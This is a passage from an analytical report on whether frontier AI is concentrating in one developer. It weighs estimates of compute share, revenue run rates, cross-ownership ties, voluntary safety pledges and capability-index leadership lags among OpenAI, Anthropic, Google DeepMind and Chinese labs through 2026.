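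The division among the five barely changed, but their combined share of the world's compute rose from about 27% to about 38% in 2025. Their compute grew 4.2-fold that year, while the world's roughly tripled to about 16 million H100e in operation by the end of the year. Compute is becoming concentrated in these five, with no sign yet that it is shifting toward just one of them.

We would expect a flat index both in a stable balance and in the early years of a race toward a decisive lead, so the flat index does little to distinguish them (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). A year in which one developer doubled its share would have been far more informative.

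Nobody can say with confidence which developer had the most compute. OpenAI has the highest median estimate, but its interval lies entirely within DeepMind's. If the errors are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, OpenAI had about a 60% chance of being ahead of DeepMind. The order can be clear even when intervals overlap, because two estimates can share an error that moves both in the same direction. For example, Epoch considers Anthropic almost certainly well behind OpenAI at the end of 2025, although their intervals overlap.

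The choice of which developers to count affects the HHI more than any of this. Chinese laboratories compete at the frontier, but Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the first edition covers only American developers because its researchers know that industry better. If a single Chinese developer used all of the million H100e that Chinese companies own, an extreme assumption, the HHI would fall to about 1,840. If shares are calculated from all the AI compute in the world, the five American developers contribute only about 325 points.

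### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its capacity over time. It reported that capacity as electrical power, with 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch converts the last figure into H100e as follows.

1. It starts from 1,900 megawatts (MW) and allows for rounding of up to 50 MW either way.
2. It asks what the figure measures. Epoch gives a 90% chance that it is the power drawn by the computing equipment, and a 10% chance that it also includes cooling and other overheads, in which case the equipment's power would be lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. After a further allowance for errors in OpenAI's own number, the median is 1,950 MW.
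3. It divides that power among types of chip. OpenAI uses mostly Nvidia chips on contracts of several years, so Epoch assumes that each year's additions match what Nvidia was selling at the time, with a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation.
4. It divides the power for each type by the power one chip needs, including its share of the server and other equipment, and converts the resulting number of chips into H100e.

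An H100 needs about 1,453 watts in this calculation, so one megawatt runs 688 of them. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, so one megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100e. With roughly three H100-generation chips for every two Blackwell chips, the average is about 945 H100e per megawatt, and 1,950 MW supports 1.84 million H100e. The full model also includes even older, less efficient chips, and its median is 1.74 million.

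The estimate could easily be wrong about the chip mix, which matters because a megawatt of Blackwells provides three-quarters more computing power than a megawatt of H100s. If installation takes longer than assumed, the fleet has fewer Blackwells and the total is lower. What the disclosed 1.9 GW covers matters even more. If it included overheads, the estimate would drop to just over 1 million H100e.

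As a check, Epoch also estimated OpenAI's computing power from the $16.3 billion it reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025, and got 1.64 million H100e. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending-based estimate is 506,000 H100e and the power-based estimate is 384,000. With the spending-based figures for OpenAI, the index falls slightly, from about 2,300 in 2024 to about 2,200 in 2025. It rises slightly with the power-based figures, so the direction of change in 2025 is unknown.

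### What the estimates cannot settle

Google and Meta do not disclose how much of their compute goes to their frontier laboratories, so that share is the main source of error in estimates for them. Epoch estimates that 69% of the 5 million H100e Google owned was operational. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, whose customers include businesses using Gemini models as well as outside renters of compute. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's work took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall. That gives about 1.6 million H100e, but DeepMind's share could plausibly have been anywhere from a third to two-thirds. Epoch had even less information for 2024 and calls its range for DeepMind's share that year "a fairly unprincipled guess".

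Meta's chips also run the systems that choose posts and advertisements on its social networks. Epoch attributes about half of Meta's operating chips to its frontier AI lab, with a range of 33% to 80%.

The Anthropic figure is based on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. OpenAI had an interest in that number, and it fits poorly with reported spending. The memo implies that Anthropic had about 75% as much power as OpenAI, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or a late surge in Anthropic's capacity could explain the discrepancy. Epoch's separate estimates give the memo some support. They put two Amazon sites that probably serve Anthropic at a combined 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, and Anthropic rents more chips elsewhere.

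Some of these errors would change the HHI only slightly. If DeepMind's true figure were at the bottom of its interval, the index would still be about 2,220, but DeepMind would rank third and OpenAI would lead Anthropic by nearly 50%. If it were at the top, the index would be 2,450 and DeepMind would lead OpenAI by almost 50%. The ratio of first to second is therefore very uncertain.

Total compute is also only a rough measure of the compute used to improve models. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, which left nearly 900,000 H100e for research and training. Tom's Hardware calculated in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent at least 66% of its compute budget on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If the same proportion held at the end of 2025, Anthropic had almost 800,000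 H100e for that work, and the two companies were much closer on this measure than in total compute.

Allocation can also change faster than ownership. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent a SpaceX data centre of about 280,000 H100e that SpaceXAI had been using. Moving that much compute from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the table would raise the index by almost 130 points, several times the change over all of 2025. A bigger reallocation is possible inside Google, whose operating fleet was about 3.4 million H100e, twice what OpenAI used. Google is unlikely to give DeepMind everything, because it also has to serve cloud customers and run its search business, but among the five it had by far the most room to increase its laboratory's compute without buying more chips.

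### Where the growth rates lead

If the leading developers keep growing faster than the industry, they will eventually use most of its chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) illustrates this with a simple projection for OpenAI and Anthropic. The two start with a joint share of 20% of the world's compute, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples. Their share is then multiplied by 4/3 each year:

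share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

The result is 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five.

The projection's starting point is reasonable. Epoch's later median estimates for the two add up to 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, which is 18% of the world's operating compute if chips take one quarter to install and 24% if they take two. The growth rates are less certain, and small changes in them greatly change the result, as these variations show.

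| Yearly growth, the two developers | Yearly growth, world | Joint share after 2.5 years | Joint share after 5 years | Formula reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3× | 20% | 20% | Never |
| 3× | 2.5× | 32% | 50% | 8.8 years |
| 4× | 3× | 41% | 84% | 5.6 years |
| 4× | 2.5× | 65% | Over 100% | 3.4 years |

The world's total AI compute could plausibly grow 2.5× a year. According to Epoch AI, the compute in newly sold chips has grown at about that rate since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales continue on that path, growth in the total stock will approach the same rate. Epoch finds some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations.

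The projection fails well before the two developers' share reaches 100%. Suppose they use two out of every three chips in the world. A year later, their use would have quadrupled to eight chips and the world's total would have tripled to nine, leaving everyone else with the one they already had. Above a two-thirds share, which the original projection reaches after 4.2 years, the two could keep quadrupling their chips only if other users gave some up.

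Some of those users own their chips and have good reasons to keep them. If Google keeps the half of its compute that doesn't serve its cloud business, and Meta and the Chinese companies keep all of theirs, then at current ownership shares OpenAI and Anthropic could not get about 28% of the world's compute, however much they paid. Their combined share could not exceed about 72%, so the 84% figure is better read as a sign that present growth rates cannot last than as a forecast.

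Either the two developers must then slow to the industry's pace of growth, or the industry must speed up to match theirs. Epoch estimates that sustaining fourfold growth for the whole industry would require capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically. The ceiling is therefore a weaker obstacle in the fast scenarios that worry people most, since a developer whose AI had set off such growth could help pay for the expansion.

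### Why two firms and not one

Even taken at face value, the projection ends with two large users. If they split an 84% share evenly, each would have 42% of the world's compute, and the effective number of users could be as high as 2.8. If one of them had the whole 84%, the effective number would be at most 1.4. The joint share is the same in both cases, so showing convergence on one developer would require separate evidence that one of the two is permanently outgrowing the other.

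The latest growth figures, from Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* in November 2026, show Anthropic's compute spending growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If it spends only as much in the fourth quarter, its 2026 total will be about $29 billion, or 58% of the $50 billion that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified his company would spend. In 2025, Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI.

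For now, Anthropic, the smaller of the two, is catching up with OpenAI. If each company's capacity grew as fast as its spending from the end of 2025, Anthropic's would match OpenAI's around the spring of 2027. If those rates continued, Anthropic would have twice OpenAI's compute by late 2029. This would look like a stable balance at first and like convergence later, even though neither company's growth rate had changed.

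Spending is only a rough guide to capacity. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so tripling spending in a year could buy nearly four times the compute. But rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Anthropic later bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at well above its long-term rates, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

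Contracts make another year of rapid growth plausible. Another year of fourfold growth would cost Anthropic roughly $100 billion, and it has already committed to pay about $70 billion over the next twelve months, almost all of it for computing. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's case to argue that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom and its financial partners plan more than 20 GW for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 3.3 GW at the end of 2025.

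These plans are again more consistent with two leading developers than with one. The same supplier is building for both, and most of the companies that own the chips have no obvious reason to want only one customer. A contract giving one developer exclusive use of a large share of new chip production would be a much stronger sign of convergence than another year of growth by both.

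## Are revenue and corporate control concentrating?

Revenue helps a developer pay for its next chips, so a change in who earns the most can come before a change in who has the most compute. The evidence on revenue is uneven. Anthropic had to disclose its finances when it listed its shares in November 2026. OpenAI is still private, and most of its publicly known figures come from anonymous sources.

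### What the two companies earn

Most reports give a company's run rate, or annualised revenue, which Epoch AI defines as recent revenue, such as last month's, extrapolated over a year. The table combines totals from Epoch AI (2026) with the run rates Anthropic announced when raising money, listed in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Anthropic's latest figure is from a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's is from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

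| Date | Anthropic, $bn | OpenAI, $bn | Both, $bn | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | – | – | 2.1 | Epoch AI |
| Start of 2025 | about 0.9 | about 5.6 | 6.5 | Same source; the split assumes tenfold growth at Anthropic in 2025 |
| Start of 2026 | 9 | about 21 | 30 | Same source; OpenAI by subtraction |
| February 2026 | 14 | – | – | Company statement |
| End of March 2026 | 30 | – | – | Epoch AI |
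| May 2026 | 47 | – | – | Company statement |
| August 2026 | – | – | 105 | Epoch AI |
| September 2026 | – | about 50 | – | Press reports of what OpenAI told investors |
| 31 October 2026 | 81 | – | – | Company filing |
| End of November 2026 | – | about 50 | – | Unnamed sources |

When sales grow quickly, the run rate is well above booked revenue, the amount a company records in its accounts for a period. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of about $9 billion but booked only $4.6 billion for the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). If the company annualised a single month, its $81 billion run rate implies sales of about $6.8 billion in October 2026, compared with an average of $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter, when it booked $17 billion. Run rate also has no standard accounting definition, and Augment points out that some companies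 annualise recent bookings instead of revenue.

Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through cloud companies differently. When a customer buys Anthropic's Claude models through an Amazon, Google or Microsoft account, the cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue and the fee as a cost. OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to the Russian-language report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026).

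The accounting difference matters because 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Google, Amazon and Microsoft's clouds, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Anthropic's fees to sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from almost nothing a year earlier. Subtracting that increase would cut its half-year revenue by about 17%. The same percentage cut in the third quarter would leave Anthropic with about $14 billion, against OpenAI's $10 billion. Counting the full price of OpenAI's cloud sales instead would narrow the gap by an unknown amount. The accounting difference therefore explains some of Anthropic's lead, but probably not all of it.

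OpenAI's $10 billion is also less certain than Anthropic's $17 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributed the figure to a person familiar with the matter, as did a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Both reports trace the figure to what OpenAI told its investors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The later report that OpenAI's sales had stalled also relies on unnamed sources. Eastmoney's *营收增长失速！OpenAI 11月年化收入500亿美元 比预期少20%* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal account in which they describe weak spending by consumers and businesses. The account attributes the slowdown to a lukewarm reception of the GPT-6.2 model.

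### A small group with a changing order

The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew fiftyfold between the start of 2024 and August 2026. Growth has probably slowed since. The two companies' latest figures add up to about $131 billion, 25% more than in August, which is still roughly threefold growth per year. Anthropic warns in its filing that its growth may slow sharply, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*.

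OpenAI's revenue run rate was about six times Anthropic's at the start of 2025 and a little over twice Anthropic's a year later. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's was 1.6 times OpenAI's. The effective number of firms in this two-firm group rose from 1.3 to 1.7 and then to 1.9. The two became more equal while the leader changed, which is some evidence for a stable balance.

Anthropic's share of its combined revenue with OpenAI has risen from 14% to 30% to 62%. The rise at first made the two companies more equal, but now that Anthropic has more than half, any further rise will make them less equal. It's too early to say that this has begun. In the third quarter the two grew at almost the same rate, 47% for Anthropic and nearly 50% for OpenAI, and the only sign of a widening lead is the reported stall in November. In mid-November reporters described OpenAI as the company with new momentum,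 so a single quarter is a poor guide to the trend.

The gap between these two and most other developers is much wider. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earned about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Epoch AI counted revenue from consumer apps, model access, projects for businesses and governments, and licensing fees, as well as indirect income through cloud services and advertising. This single snapshot shows that revenue is highly concentrated, but not whether concentration is changing.

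Revenue can also understate how widely people use a model, because a cheap model can spread widely without earning much. In June 2026, Chinese models processed about three times as many tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) as American models on OpenRouter, a service that programmers use to access many companies' models. OpenRouter's users may not be typical, however.

These figures give rough market shares for the third quarter of 2026. If the six Chinese firms together earned 10% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue, Anthropic had 57% of the total, OpenAI 34% and the Chinese firms 9%. The HHI is then about 4,400 and the effective number of firms 2.3, about half the 4.5 found for compute. Much of the difference comes from leaving out Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, whose model revenue is mixed with income from their larger businesses. If Google earned as much from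 its models as OpenAI did, the effective number would be 3.2.

### From revenue to compute to better models

A developer that earns more can rent more compute, train better models and serve more customers, which brings in more revenue. Anthropic's sales only recently began to cover its spending on compute and infrastructure. In the first half of 2025 it earned about 50 cents for every dollar it spent on them, and a year later it earned $1.82. In the third quarter of 2026 the figure was $1.70, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026).

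This loop can enrich several developers at once. For it to favour only one, a lead in revenue must produce a larger lead in the next round. Suppose the leader earns *r* times as much as its rival, and one round later earns

*r*^*k*

times as much. If *k* is above 1 the lead grows, and if *k* is between 0 and 1 it shrinks. Starting from today's ratio of 1.6, five rounds with *k* = 1.2 would produce a ratio of 3.2, while five rounds with *k* = 0.8 would reduce it to 1.2.

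OpenAI's sixfold lead at the start of 2025 later disappeared, whereas it should have grown if *k* were above 1. Demand for Anthropic's coding tool and investors' willingness to fund the smaller company evidently mattered more than past revenue. The feedback could become stronger if AI systems take over most AI research, because companies could then turn compute directly into research labour.

If one developer gained share in consumer, coding and enterprise markets at the same time, that would be evidence of a stronger loop. For now, Anthropic and OpenAI have different strengths. Anthropic has almost 12,000 customers that each pay it at least $100,000 a year, up from under 1,000 the year before, Hindustan Times reports. OpenAI has about 100 million paying ChatGPT customers, 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The difference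 is not clear-cut, because OpenAI's president says businesses already supply most of its revenue. The case for convergence would be considerably stronger if Anthropic won over many of ChatGPT's consumers while still gaining in coding.

Investors can keep a follower competing even when its revenue doesn't cover its costs. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). But it had more than $100 billion in liquid funds at the end of September and was raising $20 billion more, according to the German news report *Presse* (2026). The combined funds would last nearly three years at the expected rate.

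OpenAI had originally planned to raise $30 billion, so the smaller round is a mild warning. Anthropic's listing raised over $107 billion, including a private sale of shares, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). A failed funding round at OpenAI would be stronger evidence of concentration if Anthropic could still raise money easily. A fall in investment that hit both companies would not favour either.

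It is hardest to tell from outside whether customers have stopped switching developers. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by the token, and the cloud companies that sell Claude also sell their own models, so leaving should be fairly easy. OpenAI grew after it cut prices and released new models, then reportedly stalled after GPT-6.2. This could be because buyers respond to each release, or because customers who never considered leaving changed how much they spent. A better measure would be the share of large customers who move at least half their spending to another developer each year. If that share fell even when a rival offered something better or cheaper, customers would probably be locked in.

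### How independent are the rivals?

Anthropic rents much of its compute from companies that compete with it. It agreed to pay SpaceX, the owner of SpaceXAI, $1.25 billion a month through 2029, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It also owes cloud companies minimum payments even if it doesn't use the capacity: $114.5 billion to Google by 2033, $110 billion to Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, according to Hindustan Times. Its purchase and lease commitments total $900.9 billion, and it expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. That is more than $100 billion a year, well above its current run rate.

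Some of these suppliers are also shareholders. Google held roughly 14% of Anthropic in June 2026 and is contractually capped at 15%, according to Fortune (2026). *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google promised up to $40 billion more in April and can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Amazon is capped at 12%. Its shares carry no votes, and it has no board seat or observer, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom and several other suppliers bought shares privately when Anthropic listed.

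Two acquisitions in 2026 went further than these ties. SpaceX bought Cursor, a coding tool built on AI models, and Nvidia bought Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing open-weight models.

| Tie | What the partner gains | Independent decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX buys Cursor | Control of a coding tool | One fewer, but the same number of frontier developers |
| Nvidia buys Hugging Face | Control of a distribution site | One fewer, but the same number of frontier developers |
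| Google invests in Anthropic | A share of its value and conditions on some funding | No change |
| Amazon invests in Anthropic | A share of its value, without votes | No change |
| SpaceX, Amazon and Google rent compute to Anthropic | Income and bargaining power | No change |

Neither acquisition merged two frontier developers, so an HHI for developers' revenue would barely change. A merger of two developers adds twice the product of their shares to the index, so one between Anthropic and OpenAI would add about 3,900 points to the estimate above. Buying a company elsewhere in the supply chain adds almost nothing but can still weaken rivals. SpaceX could steer Cursor's users toward its own models, and Nvidia could favour its own chips on Hugging Face. Other developers may also be reluctant to supply a tool that a competitor owns. It is therefore worth watching whether rivals keep access on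 equal terms.

Owning part of a rival can weaken a company's incentive to compete with it, even without control. For every dollar of value Google loses to Anthropic, it recovers 14 cents through its 14% stake. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes its cloud partners as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and warns that they can see its prices and could favour their own models. These partners also depend on Anthropic to help cover the cost of data centres they have built.

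A developer's dependence on a partner would become control if the partner could replace the developer's leaders, veto a model release or cut off most of its compute at short notice. Amazon's shares in Anthropic give it no vote on leadership or model releases. Anthropic also gets compute from several suppliers, which makes it harder for any one of them to cut off most of it. A developer that had only one supplier and couldn't afford to switch would have little real independence.

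Such ties are hard to count from public documents. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and identified eighteen relationships, but both sides named each other in only four. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, a cloud company, which disclosed the tie, but Anthropic's prospectus does not mention it. An analyst who relied on one side's filings would therefore overestimate how independent the companies are.

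### Promises among rivals

Rivals can also coordinate without any change of ownership. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. He hoped this might give safety research "even an extra year or two" (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). The same month, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who assess a developer's systems from within the company. Leading AI companies also signed a voluntary accord with the White House, and the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI.

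These promises leave the number of decision-makers unchanged. Each company still decides what to train and release, and each government can leave the talks. Stable rivals have good reason to make them because they share the risk of a serious accident. Rivals on the way to becoming a single agency would make them too, so the promises are weak evidence for either outcome, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

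Enforcement would make a difference because of the temptation to break a promise. If every developer slows down, each roughly keeps its place, but one that secretly carries on gains on the others. Let *G* be the value of that gain, *q* the chance that others detect the breach and *P* the penalty if they do. A developer that cares only about its own advantage keeps the promise when

*q* × *P* > *G*

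Embedded evaluators could raise *q* considerably, but they can raise *P* only if someone acts on what they find. Under a voluntary accord, the main penalty is a damaged reputation. If *P* is small, even certain detection will not be enough.

A common body that could inspect every large training run and stop one over its owner's objection would be stronger evidence of convergence. Whether it amounted to a singleton would depend as much on what its rules covered as on how binding they were. Under a treaty limited to safety tests, AI developers could still compete with each other, as airlines compete for passengers while obeying binding safety rules.

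Anthropic's contracts also make its promise to pace training and deployment expensive to keep. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Amodei made this promise when the company listed, and said it would not give way to business or political pressure. During a long pause, Anthropic would still owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft their minimum payments, while its revenue would probably grow more slowly. If it paused anyway and its rivals carried on, they would have time to catch up, which would make a multipolar outcome more likely.

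## How far ahead is the leading model, and for how long?

If a leading developer pauses and its rivals carry on, the time they need to catch up depends on how far behind they are. That distance can be expressed as a score gap, the difference between the scores of two developers' best models on the same day, or as a lag, the time since the leader reached the follower's current level. If a follower's best model today only matches what the leader had in March, the follower's lag is the time since March, regardless of what the leader has released after that.

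### Why a steady lag can produce a growing gap

If the leader improves at a steady rate, the two measures are related simply:

score gap = leader's rate of progress × lag

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one score per model. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. A follower seven months behind the leader would trail by 4.7 points at the slower rate and 8.8 at the faster one. The score gap nearly doubles, even though the follower can still do everything the leader could do seven months earlier. If progress reached 30 points a year, the gap would be 17.5 points.

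When the leader speeds up, a follower seven months behind keeps its old pace for another seven months, until it reaches the point at which the leader accelerated. The score gap grows during those months and then stops growing. A score gap that has been growing for less time than the lag is therefore poor evidence that the lag is getting longer.

Now suppose the follower advances by only 12 points a year while the leader advances by 15. The gap grows by 3 points every year without limit, and after two years the lag has risen from seven months to almost twelve. Forecasts of convergence depend on this second pattern, so the lag is the better measure for testing them.

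Converting between a lead in points and a lead in months is risky, because scores jump when new models arrive. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months since January 2026. But Epoch AI also gives a trend of 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate, closing an 8-point gap would take almost seven months.

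### How the index turns benchmarks into one score

The ECI assumes that each model has a single underlying capability, and that a model's expected score on a benchmark rises with it along an S-shaped curve. In the usual form of such a curve, a model of capability *C* has an expected score of

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

where *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is how steeply scores rise. Nobody sets the difficulties by hand. A statistical procedure estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, using the fact that many models have taken the same tests. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score.

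Epoch AI set the index's arbitrary scale by assigning 130 points to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the time humans need for tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

The curve also explains saturation, the point at which a test becomes too easy to separate the best models. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.3, models with capabilities of 150 and 155 would score 50% and 82%. Models at 165 and 170 would score 98.9% and 99.8%, although they are just as far apart in capability.

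A small lead on the index is weak evidence that one model is more capable than another. In its table of 1 September 2026, Epoch AI scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9). If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the chance that Fable 5 was the more capable model is only about 61%.

The order of these two models has changed more than once. In June, ProPakistani reported Fable 5 ahead by 161 to 160. In Epoch AI's figures a few weeks later, GPT-5.5 Pro led by 0.3 points, and by September Fable 5 led again. The order can change without any change to the models, because Epoch AI re-estimates every score when new results come in.

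### Seventeen new leaders, but nine changes of developer

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* described this as 17 changes of lead.

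That description overstates the turnover, because a developer that replaces its own best model keeps the lead. Epoch AI's September table also shows 17 new leading models after GPT-4, the last of them Fable 5. The lead passed from one developer to another in nine of those cases, and from one OpenAI model to another in the other eight.

| Developer in first place | From | Days | Leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
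| OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 | 1 |
| Anthropic | February 2024 | 40 | 1 |
| OpenAI | April 2024 | 72 | 2 |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 | 1 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 | 200 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | March 2025 | 16 | 1 |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | 216 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | November 2025 | 23 | 1 |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | 180 | 4 |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | Until September | At least 1 |

Between February 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI was in first place 80% of the time, Anthropic 15% and Google DeepMind 5%. Treating those shares like market shares gives an effective number of 1.5 leaders. The median time a model stayed in first place, seven weeks, does not reflect this concentration, because a single developer that kept extending its lead by releasing a better model every seven weeks would produce the same median.

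Some of the margins were also tiny when the lead passed from one developer to another. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, and Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8. If a new leader must win by at least one point, the lead changes developers six times instead of nine, and OpenAI's share of the time in the lead rises to 85%.

OpenAI's lead was usually small. GPT-4 led for a long time partly because OpenAI released nothing clearly better for over a year. At the end of 2023, the best model from another developer was about 5 points behind GPT-4. At the start of September 2025, the runner-up was about 3 points behind OpenAI, and a year later the gap between the top two was below 1 point.

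OpenAI retook first place in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI scored at 167, compared with 165 for Anthropic's best model. That was the tenth change of leading developer since GPT-4. The record has since risen to 174, according to Globaia, whose dashboard uses Epoch AI's data. Globaia counts 12 changes of leading developer, which would mean two more after Astra if it counts them the same way.

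A score of 174 would be high but within the range Epoch AI expected. Epoch AI's trend reaches 170 at the end of 2026, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176 for the next leading model. However, the dashboard's scale may differ slightly from the September table's, since GPT-4 scores 122 on the dashboard and 126 in the table.

### The distance to the rest of the field

The developers just below the top two are much closer together in score than in revenue. On 1 September 2026, the fifth-placed developer was 6.1 points behind the first. The next table compares this with the position a year earlier, using scores from the same edition of the index. The lags follow Epoch AI's method, which counts the time since the leader's score was last no more than one point above the follower's current score.

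| Place | September 2025 | Points behind | Lag, months | September 2026 | Points behind | Lag, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI | – | – | Anthropic | – | – |
| 2 | xAI | 3.1 | 0.8 | OpenAI | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | Google DeepMind | 4.2 | 4.5 | Moonshot | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| 5 | Alibaba's successor in the ranking, Anthropic | 5.6 | 4.5 | Alibaba | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| 7 | Moonshot | 9.4 | 8.5 | DeepSeek | 7.3 | 6.8 |

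Anthropic rose from fifth place, just behind Alibaba, in September 2025 to first a year later. Over the same year, the lag behind first place shrank for the second and seventh places and grew for the third and fifth. These changes in lag are small enough to depend on which week a model came out, so they show no general trend.

Three of the seven leading developers in September 2026 were Chinese: Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Every model that has led the index since 2023 is American, and up to December 2025 the best Chinese model was on average seven months behind. Epoch AI found that this lag ranged from four to 14 months and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

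| Date in 2026 | Best US model | Best Chinese model | Score gap | Lag, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 146.5 | 8.6 | 6.7 |
| 15 July | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | Qwen3.7-Max, 153.6 | 8.9 | 7.1 |
| 16 July | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | Kimi K3, 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | Kimi K3, 157.3 | 5.2 | 5.9 |

The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 cut Chinese models' lag by almost three months. The lag then grew by a day each day until the next strong Chinese model came out, as it always does between releases. The apparent trend between two dates therefore depends on whether each falls just before or just after a release, so averages over many months are more reliable.

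A new model can widen the gap in points without changing the lag in months. Astra's score of 167 widened the gap from about 5 points to almost 10, unless a stronger Chinese model had appeared in the meantime. The lag stayed at about six months because Astra's release did not change the date when American developers passed Kimi K3's level.

The true lag could be longer than these figures. Developers can tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers do so more aggressively. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight.

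Even so, a lag of about six months is surprisingly short for companies that together owned only about 5% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. Renting chips abroad and copying from American models may each explain part of it. Whatever the cause, a large advantage in compute has not yet produced a steadily growing lead, which is some evidence against convergence.

### What published scores miss

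Public indices rank the models that outsiders can test, so they may omit a developer's best model. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Partner organisations were using it before its public release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's data for that summer list an early version of the model and an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind, both without scores.

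The table of leaders lists OpenAI first from December 2025 to June 2026. If Mythos Preview was already stronger than OpenAI's best model in April, Anthropic's lead began about two months earlier than the table shows.

Holding models back distorts the lag only when developers do it for different lengths of time:

true lag = published lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

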